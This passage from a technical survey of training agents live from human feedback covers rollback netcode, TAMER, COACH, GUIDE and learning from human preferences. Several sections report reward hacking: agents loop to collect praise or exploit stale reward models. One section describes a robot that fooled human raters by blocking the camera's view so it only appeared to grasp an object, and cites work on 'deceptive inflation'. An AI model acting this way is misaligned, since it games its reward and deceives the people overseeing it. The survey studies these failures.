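Picture size mattered much more. The frame rate stayed at 30 at 256 by 256 pixels, then dropped to 12 at 512 by 512 and 3.4 at 1,024 by 1,024. At the largest size, the round trip took 283 ms, longer than over the simulated worldwide connection. Aydın and colleagues tested with pictures of random noise, which barely compresses, so a maze drawn in a few flat colours should do better on a system that compresses its pictures. MUG's server avoids most of this traffic by sending a list of shapes for the browser to draw.

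None of these tests is described as having an agent that learned during the run, so the frame rates are best read as upper limits for live training on similar hardware.

### Running the environment in the browser

Running the maze in the participant's browser avoids the network delay, but Multi-User Gymnasium's *Browser-Side Execution* lists several drawbacks. The participant has to wait 30 to 90 seconds while Python and its packages load, and the code then runs at about 50 to 70% of its normal speed. The browser-compatible cooking game would therefore run at roughly 225 to 315 steps per second instead of 450, which is still far more than a participant needs.

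With two participants, each browser's copy of the game also needs the other person's inputs, and waiting for them would bring the network delay back. MUG instead predicts these inputs and corrects any mistakes afterwards, a technique called rollback that comes from online fighting games.

Suppose Anna and Ben are in a maze with a door that stays open only while a figure stands on a plate. At frame 100, Anna's browser has received all the inputs so far and saves the state of the game. Ben's figure is on the plate, and Anna's is in front of the open door. At frame 101, Ben moves his figure off the plate, but his input takes 100 ms, or three frames, to reach Anna's browser.

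Anna's browser has received no input from Ben for frames 101 to 103, so it repeats his last known input and keeps his figure on the plate. Anna waits for one frame and then presses right twice. On her screen, her figure walks through the door.

Ben's message arrives just before frame 104. The browser finds that his real move differs from the predicted one and restores the state it saved at frame 100. It then replays frames 101 to 103 without drawing them, using Ben's real move and Anna's original key presses. This time the door closes in frame 101 and blocks both of Anna's steps. When the browser draws frame 104, her figure is back outside.

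Rollback only works if the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always lead to the same result. Otherwise the two copies would diverge even when both had every input. The environment can still contain chance events if both browsers draw the same random numbers. It also needs functions that save and restore its complete state, including the position of the random number generator. Without that position, a replay would produce different chance events.

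Multi-User Gymnasium's *Quick Start* says that a participant's own inputs take effect immediately, but the default settings delay them by two frames. The delay gives the other person's input time to arrive, so the browser has to predict it less often. Two frames last 67 ms at 30 frames per second and 133 ms at 15, the highest rate the guide recommends for games with several people. The guide says rollback works well with round trips of up to about 150 ms. The volleyball example has a stricter limit and does not pair people whose round trip exceeds 100 ms. Their messages should take at most about 50 ms each way, so on a steady connection most will arrive within the two-frame delay.

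By default, the browser can go back at most eight frames. Replaying eight steps of the cooking game at 225 to 315 steps per second would take 25 to 36 ms, about as long as a whole frame at 30 frames per second. An environment that is fast enough to play may therefore be too slow to replay those frames in time. Two computers rarely run at exactly the same speed, so GGRS checks whether one has got ahead and slows it down.

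McDonald and Gonzalez ran all their human-participant experiments on a server. They explain how rollback works, but their results don't show how people play or learn with it.

### What happens when the agent has to learn as well

The slowest design, in which the server waits for the participant's answer, has advantages for training. The server can record each action with the picture the participant was responding to, update the agent on the same machine, and use the new policy at the next step. However, the participant sees a low frame rate and a pause at every update.

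Training is harder to run in the browser because the browser version of Python can't run PyTorch or TensorFlow, the usual libraries for training neural networks. To replace the fixed policy file in Multi-User Gymnasium (MUG) during play, a lab would have to collect the steps from the browser, update the policy on its own machine, export it and send the new file back. MUG uploads its data periodically. If it did so every 10 seconds, training took 20 seconds and replacing the file took 5, the agent could respond to a score as much as 35 seconds late. At 30 frames per second, the old policy would control the agent for more than 1,000 frames in that time.

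With rollback, the new policy also has to take effect at the same frame in both browsers. If each browser computes the agent's moves separately and one switches three frames before the other, the agent may turn left in one copy of the maze and right in the other. Replaying the inputs wouldn't fix this difference, because a late key press didn't cause it.

Rollback also makes the record misleading. After the correction, Anna's two presses appear next to a closed door, as if she had tried to walk into it twice, when she pressed right because her screen showed an open door. An agent trained to imitate her from the corrected record would learn a mistake she didn't make. The volleyball example adds to the mismatch by moving figures smoothly to their corrected positions over 300 ms, so for about nine frames the screen shows positions that aren't in the game's true state. A study that trains on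 such data needs to save both what the participant saw and the corrected state, or leave out the frames affected by each correction.

A compromise is to keep the official copy of the game on a server and let the participant's computer run slightly ahead of it. Metabrew's *Rock and rollback realtime multiplayer games with Bevy*, a developer's account of experiments with a game engine, describes this design. The participant's computer runs the same physics code as the server and stores the last few frames. When an update from the server differs from the stored frames, the computer restores the server's version and replays the frames since then. A learner could run beside the server, use a graphics card and train on the server's copy of the game, while the participant still saw an immediate response to each key press.

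The participant's computer would then have to predict the agent's moves too. It could use a copy of the policy, but it would need a new copy after every update, and exploration would still cause errors. An agent that chooses 30 moves per second and picks one in ten at random makes about three random moves per second. Unless the participant's computer has the same random numbers in advance, most of those moves will cause a visible correction.

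## Scoring the agent's behaviour as it acts

A person can take part in training with just two keys, one for "good" and one for "bad". The learning program needs a rule for interpreting each press. A "good" press could mean that the last move was right, or only that it was better than the agent's usual moves. If the program treats each "good" press as a point to collect, the agent may learn to collect points and never finish the task.

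### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They reasoned that a person can judge a move with its consequences in mind. In the maze, a participant who knows where the treasure is can approve a good turn as soon as the agent makes it.

At each time step, a TAMER agent checks whether the participant has given a score $h$ since the last step. If so, it compares $h$ with the score that its model, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, predicted for the action it took, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. It then predicts a score for every action available in the current state and takes the one with the highest prediction:

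$$a = \arg\max_{a} \hat{H}(s,a)$$

Unlike Q-learning's formula, this one has no term for the value of the next state. The agent doesn't look ahead, because the participant is supposed to have done so already. In ordinary reinforcement learning terms, the discount rate is 0, according to the University of Texas at Austin's description of TAMER. The agent also ignores any reward from the environment, so a participant could also train it to avoid the treasure.

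If the participant gives no score, the model stays as it is. Silence might mean that the participant approves, has looked away, or has left.

TAMER also usually works without random exploration. Suppose the model predicts 0.3 for going left at a junction and 0.1 for going right. The agent goes left until the participant has punished it enough to bring that prediction below 0.1, and then it tries right. This works if the participant recognises bad moves, but it fails if they don't know about the best move, because they won't punish the agent for a decent alternative.

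Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by scoring their behaviour, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. An earlier learning method had needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Most participants stopped scoring by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Human scores gave the agents a much faster start, but programs that practised alone for thousands of games eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines.

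### Which action was the score for?

Knox and Stone's Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, which left people time to judge each placement. In their other test, Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. The car chose a new action about every 150 ms, but people need at least 200 ms to react, so the car had already started another action by the time a key press arrived.

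TAMER deals with this by spreading each score over several recent actions. Knox and Stone assume a probability distribution $f$ for the participant's delay. An action that began $t_i$ seconds before the key press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it receives the credit

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

which is the probability that the participant was responding to that action. For Mountain Car, they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely.

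Suppose a participant presses "good", worth +1, just as an action ends. The program looks back over the last four actions, each 0.15 seconds long. The latest gets no credit because nobody could have reacted to it yet. The one before it covers 0.1 seconds of the 0.4-second credit window, so it gets 0.25. The two earlier actions lie fully inside the window and get 0.375 each.

| When the action took place | Credit | Predicted score before | Predicted score after |
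|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s before the press | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.375 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.375 | 0 | 0.15 |

The credit-weighted average of the old predictions is 0.2, so the error is 0.8. With a step size of 0.5, each prediction rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × its credit. One press therefore also rewards actions the participant didn't have in mind. Over many presses, an action that deserves praise should fall inside the window more often than its neighbours.

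In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people did better over the first five attempts than two versions of Sarsa that Knox and Stone had tuned carefully. After that, the version tuned for longer training caught up. The agents trained by the five least successful trainers did somewhat worse than that version.

### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER used a linear model and descriptions of the game that programmers had prepared by hand. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network in *Deep TAMER*, so that the agent could learn from the picture on the screen. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where two successive pictures together contain 51,200 numbers. A few hundred key presses could not train a network of that size from scratch, so they first trained part of it, without any participant, to compress pictures from random play into 100 numbers. Only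 the small remaining part had to learn from the participant's scores.

They also changed how the model learns from a score. The original TAMER compares the score with the weighted average of the predictions in the window, so one prediction that is too high can hide another that is too low. Deep TAMER compares the score with each action's prediction separately and multiplies each squared error by a weight $w$, which is the credit from the formula above:

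$$\ell = w\left[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\right]^2$$

Like CREW's version of TAMER, Deep TAMER keeps learning from a buffer of past scores between presses. Participants gave a score about once every 25 steps, while the program updated from the buffer every 10 steps. A 15-minute session produced roughly 1,000 scores.

Nine people trained agents this way for 15 minutes each, after a 10-minute practice session. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes, and six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that played better than they did. Trainers who bowl poorly can still judge a throw by how many pins fall. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same time. Warnell and colleagues chose Bowling partly because such algorithms do badly at it even after tens of millions of steps, so the result shows how much live scores from a person can help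 in a favourable case.

Participants tended to wait for the pins to fall before scoring a throw, so their scores came two to four seconds after it. Warnell and colleagues used a credit window from 0.2 to 4 seconds, which gives a little over half of the credit to actions more than two seconds old. They also tried a distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, which gives such actions only about 1%, and the agents learned less well. Different people trained the two versions, nine in one group and eight in the other, so differences between the trainers may explain part of the result. Still, the right delay probably depends on what people wait to see as well as on their reaction time.

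### When scores become ordinary reward

A more obvious approach is to feed the scores into Q-learning as reward and let the agent maximise their total. One danger is that the agent will repeat a loop to collect praise, as the maze agent did when it kept stepping in and out of a corridor. The participant in that example never punished the agent for leaving, but even with punishment, a loop can form if the praise is stronger.

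Suppose the participant gives +1 for each move towards the treasure and −0.5 for each move away, and these scores are the only reward. Reaching the treasure ends the attempt. With a discount rate of 0.9, an agent one move from the treasure can finish and earn 1. If it turns back, it loses 0.5 but can then earn +1 for approaching again, and repeat this forever. Repeating the cycle is worth about 2.1, so the agent turns back.

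Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem and trace it to people's observed tendency to give more positive scores than negative ones. They found that in tasks with a goal that ends the attempt, the agent has to discount future scores heavily. In the example, a rate of 0.5 makes turning back worth at most 0.25, so the agent finishes. TAMER uses a rate of 0, which removes the incentive entirely.

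Another solution is to change the task so that reaching the treasure doesn't end it. If the agent returns to the start and the participant keeps scoring, the direct route earns +1 on every move, which at a rate of 0.9 is worth 10. Turning back is never worth more than 8.5. Knox and Stone (2014) found that making simple tasks continuous reduced the problem and sometimes solved it, and they used this change to train agents that look ahead. They argue that looking ahead helps an agent learn about the task at a higher level. A TAMER agent learns which moves a participant likes, but it may not learn the goal those moves serve.

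### Scores relative to the agent's habits

TAMER's designers expected people to raise their standards as the agent improved, but hadn't tested this. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested it with a virtual dog. Mechanical Turk participants had to train the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every move, they set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats.

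The dog wasn't learning. In the first two attempts, some participants saw it walk straight through the green squares, some saw it take a safe detour, and the rest saw it take the best route. In the last attempt, every participant saw it take the detour. The first step of that attempt was the same for everyone, but whether participants praised or punished it depended on what the dog had done earlier. On average, those who had seen it walk through the green squares gave the step 9.8, those who had seen the detour gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the best route gave it −10.8.

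In reinforcement learning, the advantage function measures something similar:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$ under its current policy. The advantage is positive if action $a$ is better than what the agent usually does there, and negative if it is worse. As the agent adopts a good action, that action's advantage shrinks towards zero, much as people stop praising something that has become routine.

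MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this reading. In an actor-critic algorithm, one part of the program chooses actions and another part, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. In COACH, as *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes it, the person takes the critic's place. After a score $f$ for action $a$ in state $s$, the policy's parameters $\theta$ change by

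$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi_{\theta}(s,a)}{\pi_{\theta}(s,a)}\,f$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi_{\theta}(s,a)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action more likely. The agent collects more scores for actions it chooses often, and dividing by the action's probability stops it from favouring them for that reason alone. Suppose a single parameter controls whether the agent turns left or right, and both are equally likely. With a step size of 1, one "good" for turning left raises its probability from 50% to 62%, and another raises it to 71%. If the participant then stops scoring, the probability stays at 71%.

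In TAMER, mild praise can make the agent less likely to repeat an action. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a wheeled robot that was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball. At first, they rewarded the robot for staying still by pressing a button many times in quick succession, and TAMER added the presses up to a large score. Later they gave a single press for the same behaviour, and the robot drove off. Suppose TAMER predicted a score of 4 for staying and 3 for moving. A new score of 1 could lower the prediction for staying to 2.5, and the robot would then move because that action had the higher predicted score.

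COACH accounts for the participant's reaction time by assigning each score to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. For the robot, this delay was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. COACH also keeps a fading record of older actions, called an eligibility trace, and the participant can choose how slowly it fades. For ordinary presses, an action's share of the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. For a special +4 press, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so one press rewarded practically everything the robot had done in the session.

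The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER it learned three of them, but failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler ones. One of those two was going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. The trainer was a co-author of the paper and knew exactly how COACH would respond to each press, so the comparison shows what an expert can do with the algorithm. The dog experiment is better evidence of how ordinary people score.

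*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to neural networks and tests it in Minecraft, where the agent learns directly from the game's images and the participant's scores.

### Scores as evidence about the right action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat "right" and "wrong" as testimony. The participant has a best action in mind, and each press is a report on whether the agent took it. Some reports are mistaken, so the program needs an estimate, $C$, of how often they are correct. If $\Delta$ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is the best one is

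$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

If 80% of the labels are correct, an action labelled "right" once has an 80% probability of being right, and one labelled "right" twice has a 94% probability. If only 55% of the labels are correct, two "right" labels raise the probability to just 60%.

The agent also learns from the environment's reward, and the program combines this with the participant's labels by multiplying the probabilities from each. Suppose the agent's own experience suggests a 70% chance that left is best at a junction with two exits, but the participant has twice labelled going right as correct. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives right an 87% chance. If the agent later gathers strong evidence for left, that evidence can outweigh the labels.

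Griffith and colleagues tested their algorithm, Advise, on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. On a scale where 0 is the agent's performance without a teacher and 1 is the best possible, Advise reached 0.77 in Pac-Man when the teacher labelled every action correctly. Adding the same labels to the reward gave 0.54. Advise did best in six of eight tests that varied how accurate the teacher was and how often it responded.

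The teacher was simulated, though, and made mistakes at random, and the program knew the teacher's true accuracy. A real participant with rising standards might call a detour "right" twice early in training and "wrong" twice later. The labels would cancel out and leave a 50% probability that the detour was right, even though the participant had consistently wanted the agent to improve.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) compares algorithms under several of these readings. A program scored agents in a simulated grid by one of three rules: the immediate reward, whether the action matched a target policy, or the advantage. TAMER did well when the scores showed whether the action matched the target policy, had trouble with advantages, and did badly with immediate rewards. Q-learning worked adequately with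 all three. Immediate rewards may be the least important case, since the paper cites behavioural evidence that people don't usually score this way.

They also found that COACH gives late and early decisions in an attempt the same weight, as if the discount rate were 1, so it can settle on a worse policy when nearer rewards should count for more. Their version, E-COACH, adds the discount and did well under all three rules. The scores in these tests were perfectly consistent, so the tests show which kinds of input each algorithm can use, but not which kind people provide.

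### Signals without a key press

A participant's face, voice or brain activity may also show what they think of a move. Knox and Stone defined the input to TAMER broadly enough to include a spoken "yes" or "no", or anything else that a program can convert into a number. A spoken word is still a deliberate score, but to use a frown or a brain response to an error, the system needs another program to recognise the signal, and that program will sometimes be wrong.

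The policy shaping formula quantifies the effect of such errors. If the recogniser is right 70% of the time, one detected frown leaves a 30% chance that the agent's action was the best one, and three frowns leave about 7%. A weak signal could therefore be useful if it came often, provided that its errors were independent. But someone who frowns when concentrating will also frown at good moves, so further frowns add little information. Different signals also have different delays, so each would need its own credit window.

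CREW's physiological recordings could supply implicit feedback. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 project that used brain signals this way to speed up reinforcement learning, but in their own 50-person benchmark the agents learned only from scores that participants gave deliberately.

### Continuous scores

Key presses are sparse, and two keys can't express much. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the participant instead uses CREW's hovering-mouse scale, which gives the program a score for every step. The program adds this score to the environment's reward:

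$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{environment}}$$

The agent then learns from the total with DDPG, a standard off-policy algorithm for actions that can take any value within a range. Because every step now has a score, GUIDE needs no credit window. It shifts all scores back by a constant delay of two seconds in Bowling and one second in two navigation games. The researchers chose these delays after trying the tasks themselves.

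This approach leads to positive circuits, and GUIDE's agents look far ahead, with a discount rate of 0.99. The design of the navigation games probably protects them from these circuits. In Find Treasure, the agent loses 1 point at every step and gains 10 at the treasure, while the participant's score is never higher than 1. Even with the highest score from the participant, a wandering agent earns a total of 0 per step, so no loop is worth more than finishing. A game without the step penalty would lack this protection.

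While the participant is scoring, another network learns to predict the scores from what the agent sees and does. When the participant leaves, this reward model supplies the scores and training continues. It resembles TAMER's $\hat{H}$, except that the agent treats its predictions as reward and adds them up over time.

Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDE with 50 people who had no training in the tasks. Each gave 10 minutes of feedback per task, and the reward model then guided the agent for another 10. (Two related papers from the same group give five minutes of feedback for Bowling.) The results differed by task:

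- In Bowling, GUIDE did only slightly better than DDPG without a participant. The agent here chose a starting position and a curve for each roll, whereas Deep TAMER's agent had to act 20 times per second. The simpler controls may explain why DDPG no longer needed much help.
- In Find Treasure, where the agent searches a maze that it can see only in part, GUIDE's agents succeeded clearly more often than DDPG's. After two minutes of feedback they were already exploring the maze more efficiently, although DDPG's agents eventually explored about as well.
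- In Hide-and-Seek, where the agent chases a moving target through a maze, GUIDE again had a clear lead.

For the two maze games, Zhang and colleagues report that GUIDE had a success rate up to 30% higher than DDPG's and reached DDPG's final level in half the training time. The agents trained by the 15 participants who scored highest on CREW's cognitive tests did better than average, and it isn't clear whether the 30% applies only to those agents or to the agents of all 50 participants.

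GUIDE's lead over a modern version of Deep TAMER was larger, up to 40 percentage points with all 50 participants. But Deep TAMER's agents didn't receive the environment's reward, and their trainers pressed buttons instead of hovering a mouse, so the comparison can't show how much of the lead came from the hovering. In the CREW benchmark, this version of Deep TAMER did about as well at Hide-and-Seek as algorithms without human feedback, even with the 15 highest-scoring participants.

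### From drifting scores to local comparisons

A reward model that predicts scores has trouble if the participant's standards change. Suppose that in the second minute a participant gives 0.6 when the agent explores a new corridor and 0.2 when it stands still. By the ninth minute they expect more, and give 0.1 and −0.4. Standing still early in training now has a higher score than exploring later on. A network trained on all the scores has to fit a compromise between the early and late ones, even though the participant preferred exploring both times.

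*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) avoids this by comparing only scores that the participant gave close together in time. Each item is a short piece of behaviour together with its score. The program compares every pair of items in a window of 10 consecutive items, which covers five seconds and contains 45 pairs. It marks the higher-scoring item in each pair as the better one, or marks a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, which is 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The window then moves along by one item. The reward model learns from these pairs as it would from preference queries. In the example, it now learns from both the second and the ninth minute that exploring is better.

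Ji and Chen reused the scores and half-trained agents from GUIDE's 50 participants and changed only the training that continued after the participants left, which lasted 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the maze games. With data from the 15 participants who had done best on the cognitive tests, the new reward models beat GUIDE's in all three tasks. With data from all 50, they did slightly worse than GUIDE's in Find Treasure. Comparing nearby scores corrects for slow changes in a participant's standards, but it can't correct scores from someone who wasn't paying attention.

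To deal with poor-quality scores, Ji and Chen combine the participants' reward models by voting. Each of the 50 models compares the items in every pair, and a tie counts as half a vote for each. If 35 models rate the first item higher, 10 rate the second higher and 5 rate them equally, the pair gets the label 0.75. Ji and Chen then train a final reward model on these labels, so a narrow majority has less influence than a clear one.

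This version gave the best results in all three tasks, whether Ji and Chen used all 50 participants or the top 15. In both maze games, it beat an expert-designed reward based on the distance to the target and the area explored. Training one model on everyone's comparisons worked better in Bowling than in the mazes, where participants disagreed more about similar behaviour.

Ji and Chen's evidence that standards drift is weaker than their other results. They show that participants gave very different scores to similar-looking pieces of behaviour, but lapses of attention or a wrong delay could have the same effect. The virtual dog experiment is more convincing because the move stayed the same and only the dog's history changed. The voting version also needs far more human time. A GUIDE agent learns from 10 minutes of one person's attention, whereas 50 such sessions take more than eight hours.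 The extra time could be worthwhile if many agents will use the same reward model, but voting gives up the chance to train an agent to one person's taste.

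## Comparing recorded clips while training continues

Pref-GUIDE derives its comparisons from scores that people gave for other reasons. A program can also collect comparisons directly through a preference query, in which it shows a person two short recordings of the agent and the person chooses the better one. The agent can train at thousands of steps per second while the person thinks about a clip that lasts less than two seconds.

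### Three processes at once

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this method up to neural networks. The system runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the agent acts and updates its policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using rewards from a reward model. The second process cuts pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person to compare, and the third refits the reward model to the answers. The agent keeps training on the current reward model until a newer one arrives.

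For each pair, the person picks the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". Paid contractors took three to five seconds per answer. In the longest experiments they compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips. Those clips cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a training run, or about half a percent, and the reward model supplies the reward for the rest.

The reward model $\hat r$ predicts a number for every step, but people only say which clip they prefer. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. It adds up the predicted rewards in each clip, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, and converts the totals into the probability that a person prefers the first:

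$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ is its action. Training then reduces the gap between these probabilities and the recorded answers:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\, y \log p + (1-y) \log (1-p) \,\big]$$

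For each pair, $p$ is the probability that the formula assigns to the first clip, and the label $y$ is 1 if the person chose that clip, 0 if they chose the other, and 0.5 for a tie. The program discards pairs marked "can't tell".

Suppose one clip shows the maze agent exploring a new corridor and the other shows it turning in circles, and their predicted rewards add up to 2 and 1. The formula gives the first clip a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second. Choosing the second also produces a gradient on the two totals about 2.7 times as large. Because people sometimes press the wrong key, Christiano and colleagues also assume that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps predictions at 95%.

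Only the difference between the clips' total predicted rewards matters. If the clips are equally long, adding 5 to every predicted reward doesn't change any of the probabilities, so the comparisons can't determine the zero point, and the program has to rescale the rewards itself. In a task that ends at the treasure, an unlucky choice of zero could bring back the positive circuits described in the previous section. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks for a different reason. An episode that stops when a robot falls over gives the agent information about the task that no person provided.

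### What people's comparisons achieved

| Task | Human comparisons | Who compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Contractors, and an author for two tasks | Between half as efficient as a simulated teacher and equally efficient on most tasks |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors | Substantial learning in most games |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Authors | Repeated flips, landing upright |
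| Running on one leg | 800 | Authors | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Authors | Level for much of each episode |

The simulated teacher in these experiments always preferred the clip with more of the task's true reward. On the four-legged Ant robot, training on people's comparisons worked clearly better than training on this teacher's. People were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which was a useful intermediate goal. Human comparisons also helped in the racing game Enduro, where an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car. The contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the agent outscored one that the same algorithm had trained on the real game score. In Q\*bert, however, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips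 of that game are confusing.

These results come from a single training run per task, compared with three to five for the simulated teacher, so small differences between the human and simulated teachers mean little. The backflip is harder to measure but closer to the method's purpose, because it had no existing reward function. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that teaching the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers spent two hours writing their own reward function for backflips, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

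Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for an Atari game, about five hours of labelling would cost $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing would cost about $25. Reducing the number of comparisons much further would therefore have saved little money.

### When all the comparisons come first

Christiano and colleagues also tested whether the comparisons had to continue during training. They gave some agents about the usual number of comparisons, but all at the start and taken from the behaviour of an untrained policy. These agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys, repeating the same sequence of movements indefinitely.

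An untrained Pong agent misses the ball most of the time, so early clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and probably very little about how to win a point. A reward model fitted to these clips can be accurate about everything in them and still have little basis for its predictions about skilled play. Training then pushes the agent towards behaviour with a high predicted reward, so the agent tends to find behaviour whose reward the model overestimates.

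In the maze, the first clips might show the agent wandering near the start, and the participant might prefer those in which it heads east. The reward model learns to predict high reward for moving east, so the agent ends up pressing against the eastern wall. It stays there unless the participant keeps comparing new clips. If the comparisons continue, the next batch includes a clip of the agent at the wall and one of it searching a corridor. The participant picks the corridor, and the reward model stops predicting high reward at the wall.

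A simulated teacher answered every query in this test correctly, so human carelessness can't explain the failure. The comparisons concerned behaviour that the agent soon abandoned, which strengthens the case for continued feedback. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) likewise reports that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when feedback had stopped. People therefore need to keep answering as the agent changes, but they may only need to make a few comparisons at intervals rather than watch continuously.

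Continued feedback doesn't necessarily produce a reward model that is correct in general. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can work well for the agent that trained alongside it but fail to train a new agent from scratch. The comparisons correct the reward model's mistakes that one agent found, and another agent may find different ones. A lab that wants to reuse a reward model should first test it on a new agent.

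### A grasp that only looked like one

A simulated robot that OpenAI was training to grasp an object learned instead to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The people comparing clips preferred this behavior because it looked like a successful grasp.

More comparisons from the same camera would have made this worse, because people would have kept judging that the pose deserved a high reward. The reward model predicted their answers correctly, but the answers were wrong, whereas in Pong the model was wrong about something people could easily have judged. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. A second camera would probably have worked too, but either fix required someone to notice first that the pose was misleading.

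*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves conditions under which training on the judgments of people who see only part of what happens is guaranteed to produce "deceptive inflation", "overjustification", or both. In deceptive inflation, the agent appears to perform better than it does, as with the gripper. In overjustification, it takes extra steps to make a good impression. If the designers know exactly what people can't see, the feedback sometimes still contains enough information to recover the true goal, but in other realistic cases it doesn't.

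### What the interface has to schedule

The program has to choose a few hundred or a few thousand pairs of clips from millions of steps. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this method did worse than random choice. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from it in Atari games and went back to random choice, which also made updates faster. Predictions can differ on a pair because it is informative, or because it shows something strange that the agent will never do again.

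*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes choosing clips from the agent's most recent behaviour instead, so that the reward model becomes accurate in the states the current policy visits. Adding this to an existing program takes only about 20 lines of code. The rule follows from the Pong failure, since answers about the agent's old behaviour do little to correct what it does now.

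The program also has to decide when to ask. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the robot comparisons before training began and then slowed down. After $T$ steps, their labelling rate was proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

so it fell to half after two million steps and to a quarter after six million. The early answers gave the agent something reasonable to aim for, and the later ones corrected the reward model as new behaviour appeared. People didn't follow this schedule exactly. The contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, sometimes found that the server had run out of clips, and worked at uneven rates. On the Hopper robot, one contractor departed from the usual schedule, and the agent's progress became irregular.

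Longer clips contain more context but take more time to watch. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and that beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length. They chose the shortest length for which this was true. Context doesn't help if the clips show different parts of a task, such as a robot reaching for a door handle in one and pulling the door open in the other. *STAIR* (2025) therefore favours comparisons between clips from the same stage of a task.

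A tie is also informative, because it pulls the two predicted totals together. Some studies don't allow ties, so when two clips are equally good, people have to report a preference they don't have. *PAWS* (2026), for example, collected 500 comparisons on each of two robot tasks from 10 people who weren't authors, and required them to choose a clip every time.

Old answers become less relevant as the policy improves, but they don't become wrong the way old scores can. For example, once the agent no longer stands still, a comparison between exploring and standing still doesn't help with its current choices. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers, to give new behaviour enough weight. Ibarz and colleagues kept every answer.

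The wording of the question affects what the reward model learns. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there. This suits the formula, which adds up reward inside the clip, but people may naturally consider what would happen afterwards too. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every move in the maze, and two clips each show two moves from a cell ten moves from the treasure. The agent ends up eight moves from the treasure in the first clip and twelve in the second. It loses 2 points in both, so under the true reward the formula gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, although most people would surely pick the first.

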